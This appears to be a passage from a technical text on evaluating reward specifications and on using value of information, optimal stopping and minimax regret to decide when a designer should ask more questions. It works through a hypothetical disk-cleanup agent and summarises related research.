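People can often say which of two runs they prefer even when they couldn't write a reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a run of states and actions. A person ranks some trajectories, the designer calculates the return of each under the candidate reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

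(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ counts pairs that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In the paper's example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, which most people wouldn't do. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. But the coefficient doesn't measure how much each disagreement matters. If the reward for staying parked were 11 instead of 0,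 only the safe trip and staying parked would be in the wrong order, and the coefficient would still be 0.67, but the car would always stay parked.

The separate counts can be more useful than the score. Suppose a person ranks ten pairs without ties, and two of those pairs differ only in whether the agent kept the legal records. A reward function that leaves out legal records ties both pairs and scores 0.89, while one that rewards deleting them reverses both pairs and scores 0.6. Many ties (a high X₀) suggest that the reward function omits something, and many reversals (a high Q) suggest that it gets something wrong. The omission scores higher, but a strong optimiser might do just as much damage with either reward function, as it did when the proxy left out well-being or gave it the wrong sign.

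Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories from a version of the hunger-and-thirst task, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw a plot of the rankings as well.

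These results show that people can use the coefficient when the ranking behind it is correct. They don't show how well people rank, because the "expert" ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, which was also used to judge the trained agents.

In a follow-up, one of the researchers ranked the clips by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the six practitioners who saw the coefficient, and 20 per cent for the five who did not. The second group's reported average and standard error are only possible if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four almost never worked. The result is encouraging, but one more reward that worked in that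 group would have doubled its average.

### Accuracy on past data

Designers who learn a reward function from data can hold some of the data back and check the learned function against it. Skalse and colleagues object that this tests accuracy only on situations like those in the data, and that an agent optimising the reward will seek out other situations.

Suppose a learned reward makes the mistake from the railway example, scoring a crash at 1 instead of 0 and everything else correctly. If crashes make up one in 10,000 cases in the data, its average error is 0.0001, yet an agent that optimises it will choose the crash and lose 0.9. An average error below 0.00009 would rule this out, because the learned reward couldn't then rate the crash above the best outcome. If crashes were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would have to be ten times smaller to rule this out.

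Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for a given data distribution, a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any error tolerance above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a learned reward can meet that tolerance and still lead to high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

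Correlation has the same weakness. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), study proxies that correlate with the true reward in the situations a reference policy reaches. Optimising such a proxy can break the correlation and leave the agent worse than the reference policy. They also show how far a designer can rely on it. If we measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and ρ is the correlation, then

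true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies behave. It is calculated by dividing the square of the new policy's frequency for each situation by the reference policy's frequency, adding up the results, and subtracting 1 from the sum. The formula holds because the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and changing the policy can raise that part's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation.

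With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 9, the lower limit is −0.34, so the agent may have become worse. An agent that makes a one-in-a-million situation certain has a χ² of almost a million, and the correlation guarantees no true gain unless the proxy has improved by more than 436 standard deviations. To use the formula, the designer also needs the correlation with r*, which they can only estimate from people's judgements of what the reference policy does.

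### Trials in test environments

The most direct method is to train an agent on each candidate specification, run it in a test environment and watch what it does. This takes a lot of computing and someone who can recognise bad behaviour, but it is the only one of these methods that always includes the actual agent, including its limits and how it interprets the specification.

Gleave and colleagues describe how a test can make a bad reward function look good. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent goes to A, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

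A trial can also make a correct reward function look bad if training fails to optimise it. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative. That description fits if the designer wants to know whether the reward is correct, or plans to use a better agent later. But a designer who is about to deploy the same agent needs to know that it will fail. The worm-hunting agent with the designer's own reward would rightly have failed a trial.

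Repeated trials can also lead to what Muslimani and colleagues call reward overfitting, where the designer keeps adjusting the reward until it suits one training algorithm or one test environment. Rare failures also take many trials to find. If an agent fails in 1 per cent of situations, 300 independent trials will miss the problem about 5 per cent of the time. For a failure rate of one in a million, getting the same chance of a miss takes about three million trials, and they have to resemble the situations the agent will meet in use.

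### Which errors each method can catch

| Method | Can catch an omission if | Can catch a false statement if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The prior includes objectives in which the missing thing matters | The prior includes objectives that contradict the statement |
| Distance between rewards | The reference reward includes the missing thing | The reference reward is right where the candidate is wrong |
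| Agreement with a ranking | The ranked runs differ in the missing thing and the person notices | The person's order contradicts the statement |
| Accuracy on past data | The missing thing varies in the data and affects the labels | The data include enough cases in which the statement is wrong |
| Trial | The agent can damage the missing thing during the test and someone checks | The agent acts on the statement during the test and someone sees the harm |

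Omissions are usually harder to catch, because a designer who leaves something out of the specification will tend to leave it out of the test too. A designer who hasn't thought of legal records will omit them from the prior and the test folder, and won't check for them afterwards. Every method can then give a good score to an agent that would delete the company's tax files. In the lunar-lander study, Muslimani and colleagues assume that the eight features they supply are enough to express the objective, so participants could get a weight wrong, but the study couldn't reveal a missing feature. Choosing which terms a reward should contain is a separate problem.

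Evidence can contradict a false statement in a specification, unless the evidence contains the same mistake. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a reward function that treats the top of the ladder as valuable in itself would agree with people's ranking of short clips and accurately predict their choices held back for testing. A trial would quickly expose the error, because anyone watching would see the player stop at the top of the ladder.

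The designer therefore gains most from a test that doesn't depend on their own idea of what matters. Someone who manages the company's records could supply the ranking or fill the test folder. They could include a tax file without knowing anything about reward functions.

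## When is one more detail worth its cost?

Asking the person who manages the company's records takes time, and so does every other way of improving a specification. To decide whether an answer is worth the time, decision analysts compare the expected result of the best choice someone could make after hearing it with that of the best choice they could make without it. The difference is called the value of information. Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, set out the method in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*.

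On this account, information has value only if it could change the choice. Someone who will carry an umbrella whatever the forecast gains nothing from checking it, however accurate it is. A detail in a specification therefore has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent would have left the old files alone anyway, a sentence about the law adds nothing to the prompt, even if it is true and important.

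### What an answer is worth

The most that any answer could be worth is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. It is the gain from learning the truth before acting:

EVPI = E[max_a V(a, r*)] − max_a E[V(a, r*)]

V(a, r*) is the value of action a if the true objective is r*, and max_a means choosing the best action. In the first term, the designer learns r* before choosing an action. In the second, they have to choose one action for all the objectives r* might be.

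In the disk-space example, the first term is 8.8 and the second is 4, so EVPI is 4.8, the same loss we attributed to the designer's silence when we split the total loss in two. If an hour of the designer's time counts as 1 unit of loss, the designer should refuse any check that takes five hours, even a perfectly reliable one.

EVPI is a good first filter because it is usually easier to calculate than the value of a particular question. *Knowledge is reward* (2021), a paper on how agents should explore, uses a similar upper limit for an agent that learns as it goes. The value of what the agent will learn later is never negative, and its upper limit depends only on how well the agent could do with full knowledge. Calculating this limit therefore doesn't require working out the best way to explore, which is much harder.

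Most answers are fallible. The value of one of these is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

EVSI = E_y[max_a E(V(a, r*) | y)] − max_a E[V(a, r*)]

Here y is the answer, and the designer picks the best action for each answer they might get. Suppose a colleague looks through the old files and gives an opinion that is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. She will call the files worthless with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she does, the probability that they really are worthless rises to 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. That is above 0.9, the point at which deleting everything becomes the better choice. If she thinks the company needs the files, the probability falls to 0.5 and the designer should delete only duplicates. The expected value with her opinion is

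0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 50 + 0.32 × 4 = 5.68

so her opinion is worth 1.68.

The opinion of a colleague who is right only 60 per cent of the time has no value here, because it can't change the designer's choice. Even if she calls the files worthless, the probability that they are rises only from 0.8 to 0.86, and the designer should still delete only duplicates. An opinion starts to have value when it is right about 69 per cent of the time.

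Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to value, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. A cautious colleague who always recognises files that the company must legally keep, but raises a false alarm about 40 per cent of worthless ones, would be right 68 per cent of the time, and her opinion would be worth 2.88 units. A more relaxed colleague who never raises a false alarm, but misses 40 per cent of the files that must be kept, would be right 92 per cent of the time, yet his opinion would be worth only 0.48. This is because, compared with deleting duplicates, missing a file that must be kept loses 54 units, while a false alarm only forgoes a gain of 6.

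To decide when to stop, the designer subtracts the cost of each possible question from its EVSI and asks the question with the largest positive difference. The designer then updates the probabilities and repeats, stopping when no question is worth more than it costs. If an hour with the 80 per cent colleague costs 1 unit, asking her has a net gain of 0.68, so the designer should ask.

The value of asking also depends on how close the choice is. In the disk-space example it changes with the designer's prior as follows.

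| Probability that the company must keep the files | Best choice without asking | EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delete everything old | 0 |
| 0.01 | Delete everything old | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | Either | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | Delete duplicates | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | Delete duplicates | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | Delete duplicates | 0.6 |

Learning the truth about the files helps most at a probability of 0.1, where the two best actions are tied, even though the designer is most unsure at 0.5. So a designer choosing which detail to settle next should start with those that could change a close decision, especially if a mistake would be serious.

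### The proof that information never hurts

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea to whole reward functions. Take a probability distribution over reward functions R, and let R̄ be their average. Turner defines the value of reward information as

VOI = E_R[V*_R] − V*_R̄

V*_R is the highest expected return any policy can achieve under R from a given starting state. The first term is the average return for an agent that learns the true reward function before acting. The second is the highest expected return under the average reward function.

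Turner proves in a few lines that this value is never negative. A policy's value under the average reward function equals the average of its values under all the separate ones, so V*_R̄ is the left-hand side of this inequality:

max_π E_R[V_R^π] ≤ E_R[max_π V_R^π]

V_R^π is the value of policy π under R. The agent must use one policy for every reward function on the left-hand side, but can choose a different policy for each on the right. It could still choose the left-hand policy every time, so it can't do worse on average with the extra choice. With the disk-space payoffs, the left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side is 8.8.

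A designer who has run out of time for questions could apply the left-hand side by giving the agent the average reward function, provided the candidates are on a common scale. An agent that maximised this average would do as well as anyone could with the same information. In the disk-space example, it would delete duplicates.

Turner does not settle when the value of reward information is small. The value is zero if a single policy is best for every reward function the designer thinks possible, and small if a single policy is nearly best for all of them. A designer may therefore be very unsure what they want and still have little reason to find out.

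### When more information makes things worse

The proof compares the best choice available with the information to the best choice available without it, so its guarantee doesn't cover a designer who uses the information badly. For example, if the designer writes the colleague's opinion of the old files into the specification as a fact, the agent will delete everything whenever the colleague calls the files worthless.

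| How often the colleague is right | Value if the designer weighs her opinion correctly | Value if the designer writes it down as fact |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −3.00 |
| 60% | 0 | −1.44 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 4.80 | 4.80 |

At 60 per cent, the agent deletes worthless files with probability 0.48, deletes files that the company needs with probability 0.08, and otherwise deletes duplicates. Its expected value is 4.8 − 4 + 1.76 = 2.56, which is 1.44 less than if the designer had not asked. By asking, the designer risked turning an omission into a misspecification, and also used the colleague's time.

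Above 69 per cent the two columns match, because an agent that weighed the opinion correctly would follow it anyway. The same sentence could still do damage later if the agent used it for a decision with higher stakes. It is safer to tell the agent where the claim came from and how reliable it is, or to leave the claim out if the agent can't make sense of that information.

A designer can also misjudge how reliable a source is. If they think a colleague is right 80 per cent of the time and the true figure is 60, they will expect to gain 1.68 but will lose 1.44. Information never has negative value under the designer's own probabilities, but it can if those probabilities are wrong.

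Something like this happened in the simulations in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020). A robot first watches demonstrations of a task, then asks questions to refine its estimate of the reward function. Starting with one demonstration helped in all three tasks, but for a robot arm, starting with three made learning slower than starting with one. The researchers think this is because good demonstrations are hard to give with the arm, so the extra ones made the robot more confident of reward functions further from the truth. If the robot had properly accounted for the quality of the demonstrations, having more of them couldn't have made its expected result worse.

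### Questions that pay only together

The one-question-at-a-time rule can make a designer stop too early. Suppose two colleagues are each right 65 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. One opinion alone has no value, because it can raise the probability that the files are worthless only to 0.88, which is too low to justify deleting everything. If both colleagues call the files worthless, the probability is 0.93 and the agent should delete everything, so the two opinions together are worth about 0.7.

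If each opinion costs 0.2, the best plan is to ask one colleague, and ask the other only if the first calls the files worthless. The expected cost is 0.2 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 0.32, which leaves a gain of about 0.39. A designer who looks only one question ahead would ask neither colleague.

Howard's 1966 paper has a milder example, in which a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Learning the costs is worth 1/96 and learning the rival bid is worth 27/96, but learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum. Two answers can also be worth less than the sum of their separate values if they overlap, and the second adds nothing if it comes from a colleague who copied the first.

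To allow for this, a designer can compare stopping now with the value of continuing, including all the later chances to stop. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, do this for scientists who have to decide when to stop running experiments. With costs written as positive numbers, the value at step k is

V_k = max{value of stopping now, E[V_{k+1}] − cost of the next experiment}

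Someone who knows the last possible step can work backwards from it. After the first colleague has called the files worthless, stopping is worth 4 and asking the second is worth about 5. If the first colleague thinks the company needs the files, the designer should stop, because no second opinion would be favourable enough to justify deleting everything. Before anyone has asked anything, continuing is therefore worth

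0.59 × 5 + 0.41 × 4 − 0.2 = 4.39

which is more than the 4 from stopping. Cheng and Huan prove that, for any fixed way of choosing experiments, the best time to stop is when stopping is worth at least as much as continuing.

They contrast this with the more common practice of stopping when some measure reaches a fixed threshold. One illustration tracks the information gained, minus costs, over several runs of the same kind of experiment. With a threshold of 1.8, one run stopped after a single experiment and missed much larger gains, while another never reached 1.8 and continued past its best point.

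Sometimes looking more than one step ahead makes no difference. In Cheng and Huan's simplest test, the experimenter learns less from each measurement of an unknown number than from the one before. The first gives 2.20 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the next three add 0.34, 0.20 and 0.14. With a penalty of 0.25 per measurement, the experimenter should stop after two, and with a penalty of 0.5, after one. The one-step rule gets both answers right because the gains keep shrinking, so a later measurement never makes up for a loss on the next one.

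Looking ahead matters more when one step determines which others are possible. In another test, a moving sensor had to find the source of a contaminant with at most four measurements, each costing 0.5. Ordinary training produced a policy that stopped after about 2.4 measurements on average. Cheng and Huan then forced most early training runs to continue past the point where the policy would have stopped, and gradually relaxed this requirement. The new policy took slightly more than three measurements and scored substantially higher. The first policy had underestimated the value of later measurements, and its early stopping kept training from correcting that estimate. The advantage largely disappeared when each measurement cost 0.8.

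A designer who always stops when the answers become dull could make the same mistake, because they would never find out what they might have learned from later questions. A simple precaution is to compare the combined value of a few questions with their combined cost. The two 65 per cent opinions together cost 0.4 and are worth 0.7, so a designer who treats them as one question will at least start asking.

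### Asking people what they want

Researchers applied these ideas to preferences long before applying them to modern AI agents. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr described a system that recommends a decision to a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. It starts with a probability distribution over the person's utility function (a numerical score for each outcome), perhaps learned from similar people. It then repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information and updates its recommendation. It stops when the expected loss from following its current recommendation, rather than the one it would make if it knew the person's utility function, falls below a set threshold.

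That expected loss is the remaining EVPI. With a threshold of 1, the system would keep asking in the disk-space example, because the EVPI is still 4.8. The rule is useful when someone wants a recommendation of a certain quality. But a large EVPI means only that knowing the truth would be valuable, and the available questions might be too unreliable or too burdensome to get closer to it.

In a 2002 paper, Craig Boutilier treated the whole interview as one sequential decision, in which each question has a cost and each answer changes the probabilities of the person's possible utility functions. The interviewer compares making the final decision now with asking another question, accounting for everything they might ask later. This comparison is hard to calculate exactly because there are infinitely many possible utility functions, so Boutilier developed approximations.

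Bıyık and colleagues ran an early test of a stopping rule in reward learning. Their robot shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which is better. It scores each question by

I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q)

where ω is the set of weights the person puts on different features of the behaviour, q is their answer to question Q, and c(Q) is the question's cost. I is the mutual information between the answer and ω, in bits. It equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. A choice between two identical options gives no information, because the person can't predict their own answer any better than the robot can. Bıyık and colleagues show that volume removal, a leading method at the time, would give such a question the highest possible score.

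Their robot stops when even the best question has a negative score, and they present a theorem that stopping then is optimal. The answers are independent of each other given the person's preferences, so a fixed list of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each question would provide alone. If no single question is worth its cost now, then no fixed list is either.

The proof leaves a gap, though, because the robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose a person cares about one of two projects and wants its files either archived or deleted, with all four combinations equally likely. They answer correctly about that project's files but at random about the other's. If the robot asks which project matters, they answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. By itself, a question about either project's files provides 0.5 bits, and the question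 about which project matters provides 0.53. If every question costs 0.6, the robot stops immediately. But if it asks which project matters and then asks about the files of the project they name, the second question provides 0.9 bits, for a total of 1.43 bits at a cost of 1.2.

Measuring questions in bits also leaves out Howard's basic point about choices. A yes-or-no question that halved the list of eight possible colours for the progress bar would provide 1 bit, more than a perfect answer about the old files. If both questions took the same effort to ask, a robot that ranked them by bits would ask about the colour first, although the answer is worth almost nothing.

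Bıyık and colleagues tested their stopping rule with simulated users in four environments, including a driving task and a robot arm. They assigned a lower cost to questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature, because these may be easier to interpret. They used 100 simulated users to set a base cost, looking for the point where the estimated weights had stopped improving much, and then tested the rule on 100 others. The rule stopped the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

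This is good evidence that the rule works as intended when people answer as the robot expects. It doesn't show that the rule saves anyone's time, because the cost was set by tuning, not by the time or effort a person spends answering. In a separate study, several people complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the system to generate each question, a delay the stopping test didn't count.

The experiments also suggest starting with information that is easy to collect. With one demonstration to start from, the robot learned as much from ten questions as it did from 20 to 35 questions without one, depending on the task. In the disk-space case, that would mean checking which files the company has kept in the past before interrupting anyone with questions.

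### Thinking as a source of information

A designer with specification uncertainty already has the facts, so their next step is often to spend another hour thinking. In a 1978 paper on decision analysis, Stephen Watson and Rex Brown showed how to value that extra thinking. Before doing an analysis, a person doesn't know how it will come out, so they can treat its result like the result of an experiment. Checking the old files against retention rules the designer already has is worth up to 4.8, the same as learning a missing fact about the law.

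A real designer has to give probabilities to the results of reasoning they haven't finished, as Marklund and colleagues do when they put a prior on r*. Textbook probability theory doesn't cover this case. It assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what they know, so an hour of pure thought could never help them.

In computer science, metareasoning means reasoning about how much to reason. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), used it to decide which moves a game-playing program should examine. Each step of the search takes time, and its benefit is the expected improvement in the program's final move. According to reading notes on Russell's work in CogSci Summaries, this approach makes two simplifications. The program evaluates one step of computation at a time, and it estimates the value of that step as if it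 had to act immediately afterwards.

Russell and Wefald showed that the second simplification doesn't hold in general, and the two 65 per cent colleagues are one example. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play which can't affect the result. Both programs judged positions the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer. A rough calculation of the value of thinking can therefore improve decisions, at least in a game with fixed rules where the program can estimate that value thousands of times, but a designer writing one specification gets far less practice.

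### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a question also takes time. Before calculating it, a designer could ask whether the calculation is worth the time, and before that, whether asking is worth the time, and so on with no natural stopping point.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study the first step of the regress. They point out that thinking about how to tackle a problem can make the later work much more valuable, but uses resources that could have gone into solving the problem. They look for the best way to divide resources between the two.

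A designer can usually limit the regress by setting an upper bound on the time spent deciding. Suppose a perfect check of the old files would take three hours and be worth 4.8 hours. Doing it would gain 1.8 hours over skipping it, so if these estimates are about right, the designer shouldn't spend more than 1.8 hours on the decision. Working out this bound takes a few minutes. The estimates could be wrong, and checking them would take more time, so at some point the designer has to rely on habit or a quick judgement.

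The regress therefore shows that nobody can fully justify a stopping rule. That is a weak reason to give up calculating, because a designer who calculates nothing still has to stop somehow, and will probably stop when they get bored or the deadline arrives. A rough comparison of benefits and drawbacks should work better than that when the stakes are high, but it isn't worth the trouble when they are low.

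### What the designer hasn't thought of

A more serious weakness is that the designer can calculate the value only of questions already on their list. A designer who has never thought of legal records can do the calculation correctly and still stop without asking about them.

They can partly correct for this with their track record. Suppose the designer has settled the legal question and now thinks the files are worthless. They also remember that in one in 20 similar jobs, something that nobody had listed made a mass deletion go badly wrong. If the loss would again be 50 and deleting duplicates would still be safe, they can value an open-ended review without knowing what it will find. A reviewer who would notice half of these problems, and who never raised a false alarm, would be worth

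0.05 × 0.5 × 54 = 1.35

That is more than the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, if the reviewer also costs 1 unit an hour. The reviewer should read the plan without the designer's checklist.

The figure of one in 20 includes only problems that were eventually discovered, so the true rate is probably higher. It is also based on past agents, and a more capable agent may free disk space in ways that no earlier one could have tried. The old failure rate is weak evidence of how often those new methods would fail. The estimate is still better than zero, which the designer would otherwise assume without noticing.

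A prior that excludes the truth causes a similar problem, even when the designer has thought of the right question. If they give a legal duty a probability of 0, they will calculate an EVPI of 0 and delete everything. If the right probability was 0.2, they lose 10.8 on average compared with someone who knew the truth. Talking to the colleague wouldn't help, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

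The usual advice is to give every serious possibility at least a small probability. If the designer gives a probability of 0.01 to the company having to keep the files, a perfect answer is worth 0.54, enough to justify half an hour of checking. But asking the colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time still doesn't help. Even if she thinks the company must keep the files, the probability rises only to about 0.04, and deleting everything still looks best. With such a small probability, the designer will therefore use only very reliable checks. Someone who trusted none of their probabilities might prefer a rule that guards against the worst case.

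Designers can also test their prior by comparing the answers they get with the ones they expected. Suppose a designer thinks that only one old folder in 100 contains anything the company must keep. They open ten at random and find two that do. If the estimate were right, a sample of ten would include at least two such folders only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the designer should rethink the estimate before deleting anything. This test requires opening some folders that, by the designer's own calculation, weren't worth opening.

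## How can a designer stop without trusting any probabilities?

To calculate the value of an answer, a designer needs a probability for each objective they might have. A designer who can't say whether the chance of a legal duty is 0.01 or 0.2 can guard against the worst case instead. They list every objective that fits the answers so far, find the most each policy could lose under any of them, and choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest.

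Decision theorists call this loss regret. For a policy π and an objective r,

regret(π, r) = max_π′ V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

V(π, r) is the value of π according to r, and π′ ranges over all the available policies. Regret is therefore how much better the designer could have done by knowing r. If R is the set of objectives still possible, the minimax regret is

MMR(R) = min_π max_{r∈R} regret(π, r)

Each answer removes objectives from R, so minimax regret cannot rise. The designer stops when it drops below a tolerance they chose beforehand.

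A simpler rule would be to choose the policy with the highest worst-case value. But if every policy does terribly under one objective, that objective can determine the choice even though the designer can do almost nothing to improve the result under it. Regret avoids this by comparing each policy with the best one available under the same objective.

### One weight and two policies

Suppose the disk-space agent can either delete everything old or delete only duplicates. How much the designer minds losing the old files is w, which ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as if the law required keeping them all). Deleting everything is worth 10 − 60w and deleting duplicates is worth 4, which matches the earlier payoffs at w = 0 and w = 1. The two policies are equally good at w = 0.1.

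| What the designer knows about w | Worst regret from deleting everything | Worst regret from deleting duplicates | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Between 0.05 and 1 | 54 | 3 | 3 |
| Between 0.1 and 1 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 1, the designer should keep asking at first. Learning that w is below 0.5 halves the range but doesn't reduce the minimax regret. Learning instead that w is at least 0.1 removes only a tenth of the range, but the designer can then stop because deleting duplicates is the best policy for every remaining value.

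Minimax regret is also an upper limit on EVPI. Under any set of probabilities, EVPI is the lowest average regret a policy can have, and an average can't be higher than the worst case. In the previous section, EVPI peaked at 5.4 when the chance of a legal duty was 0.1, just under the minimax regret of 6. So a designer who stops when minimax regret is 1 knows that no further answer about the listed objectives could be worth more than 1, whatever the right probabilities are.

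### Asking about a reward function

Craig Boutilier, whose 2002 work treated an interview as a sequence of decisions under a prior, also helped develop this alternative. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, his 2003 paper with Tianhan Wang, describes a program that chooses on a person's behalf. The program asks whether the person would prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst outcome otherwise. A "yes" means that the guaranteed outcome is worth more than l, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

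Wang and Boutilier used simulated bidders in three simultaneous auctions to test ways of choosing the next question to ask. The purely worst-case method, which picks the question whose least helpful answer reduces regret most, did very badly. It always stopped within five questions, because by then every question it could ask had at least one answer that wouldn't reduce the minimax regret. When it stopped, the minimax regret was still 0.8 on average.

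The best method weighted the two possible answers by their probabilities, assuming that all utility functions were equally likely. Average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the bidders' true regret was below 0.1 after five. The method uses probabilities only to choose questions, so, as Wang and Boutilier point out, a bad guess at them may lead to extra questions but doesn't weaken the guarantee on the final decision. A designer who distrusts their prior can still use it to decide what to ask next.

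Since 2009, Kevin Regan and Boutilier have applied minimax regret to Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), they tested it on a system that helps a person with dementia through a daily task such as washing their hands. At each of 14 steps, the system can wait, give prompts that vary in intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. The reward is the sum of terms for task completion, progress, delays and prompts, which together contain 12 unknown numbers.

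The program asks questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" It picks the state and action with the largest value of

f(s, a) · Δ(s, a)

where f(s, a) measures how often the current best policy takes action a in state s, and Δ(s, a) is the width of the range in which the reward could lie. The program sets b to the middle of that range. It therefore concentrates on rewards that are both uncertain and likely to matter to what the system does.

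About 12 questions, or roughly one for each unknown number, cut the guaranteed limit on regret to 20 per cent of its starting level. About 60, or roughly five for each number, were enough to find the optimal policy. If the first 12 questions were spread evenly, the program would have removed most of the possible regret while each number could still lie anywhere in about half of its original range. The researchers generated the true rewards themselves, so the test doesn't show how well a caregiver would answer such questions.

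Computing minimax regret in these environments is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Regan and Boutilier therefore approximate it using a small set of policies, each the best for at least one reward function that is still possible. The approximation may understate the regret by up to some error ε, so they stop only when the calculated regret plus ε is within the tolerance.

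With a fixed set of policies, it took almost 35 questions to reach the 20 per cent level, and progress stalled at about 18 per cent. The faster results came from updating the set while the program waited ten seconds for each answer, dropping policies that the answers had ruled out and adding others. With this extra computing, the person had to answer over 20 fewer questions. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) offers a faster way to find the candidate policies. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, which can be enormous, so it helps only up to a point.

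### Accepting a design under every open reading

Engineers face the same problem when they ask a program to design a part. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-Guided Clarification*, study topology optimisation, in which a program decides where to put material so that a structure bends as little as possible under load. The engineer's request may not specify exactly where the load acts or how wide a support is. The engineer lists the possible values of each missing detail, and each complete combination of values is a reading.

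For each reading t, the program computes a reference, the best design it can find. The loss of a design d is

loss(d, t) = C_t(d) / V_t − 1

where C_t(d) is the design's compliance (how much it gives under the load) in reading t, and V_t is the compliance of the reference. The program accepts a design only if its loss is at most 5 per cent in every reading that fits the answers so far.

Comparing the reference scores alone would miss how badly a design can perform under conditions it wasn't chosen for. In one of the paper's examples, two springs share a fixed amount of material, and a number θ between 0 and 1 determines how the load is divided. The best possible compliance is 1 for every θ, but the design that is best at θ = 0.5 has a compliance of 3.29 at θ = 0.2, which is 229 per cent above the best possible.

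If no computed design passes, the program asks about the detail whose worst answer would leave the smallest worst-case loss. If nothing passes after three questions, it does not commit to a design. A second version saves computing by leaving some references until it needs them to check a design. It can therefore ask a question, compute more references or commit to a design.

One task left open both the height and the width of a load, which gave six readings. The best of the first four designs had a worst-case loss of 671 per cent. Asking about the width could have left that loss just as high, but asking about the height would reduce it to at most 0.06 per cent, whatever the answer. So the program asked about the height and then accepted a design without asking about the width.

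Yang and Wang tried the method on 36 tasks taken from incomplete examples in published papers. They treated each of the 134 readings in turn as the one the engineer meant, and simulated correct answers. In the table, a design is unsafe if its loss is above 5 per cent under any reading not yet ruled out.

| Approach | Questions asked | Unsafe designs accepted, out of 134 cases | Average references computed per case |
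|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the default reading | 0 | 101 | 1.00 |
| Ask about every detail | 188 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Check the default design and ask only if it fails | 117 | 0 | 6.09 |
| Consider all computed designs | 105 | 0 | 6.10 |
| The same, with delayed references | 105 | 0 | 3.84 |
| Try one design for all readings before asking | 75 | 0 | 6.84 |

Checking the default design alone accounts for 71 of the 83 questions the main method saved. Choosing questions by worst-case loss saved no questions compared with a fixed order, although the order did matter when the researchers allowed more readings. For a designer, deciding whether to ask seems more important than choosing which question to ask.

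With delayed references, avoiding each question took about 4.6 extra references, or about three minutes of computing for two-dimensional tasks and 39 minutes for three-dimensional ones. The extra computing is worthwhile if the only person who knows the answer is away for a week, but not if a colleague at the next desk knows it.

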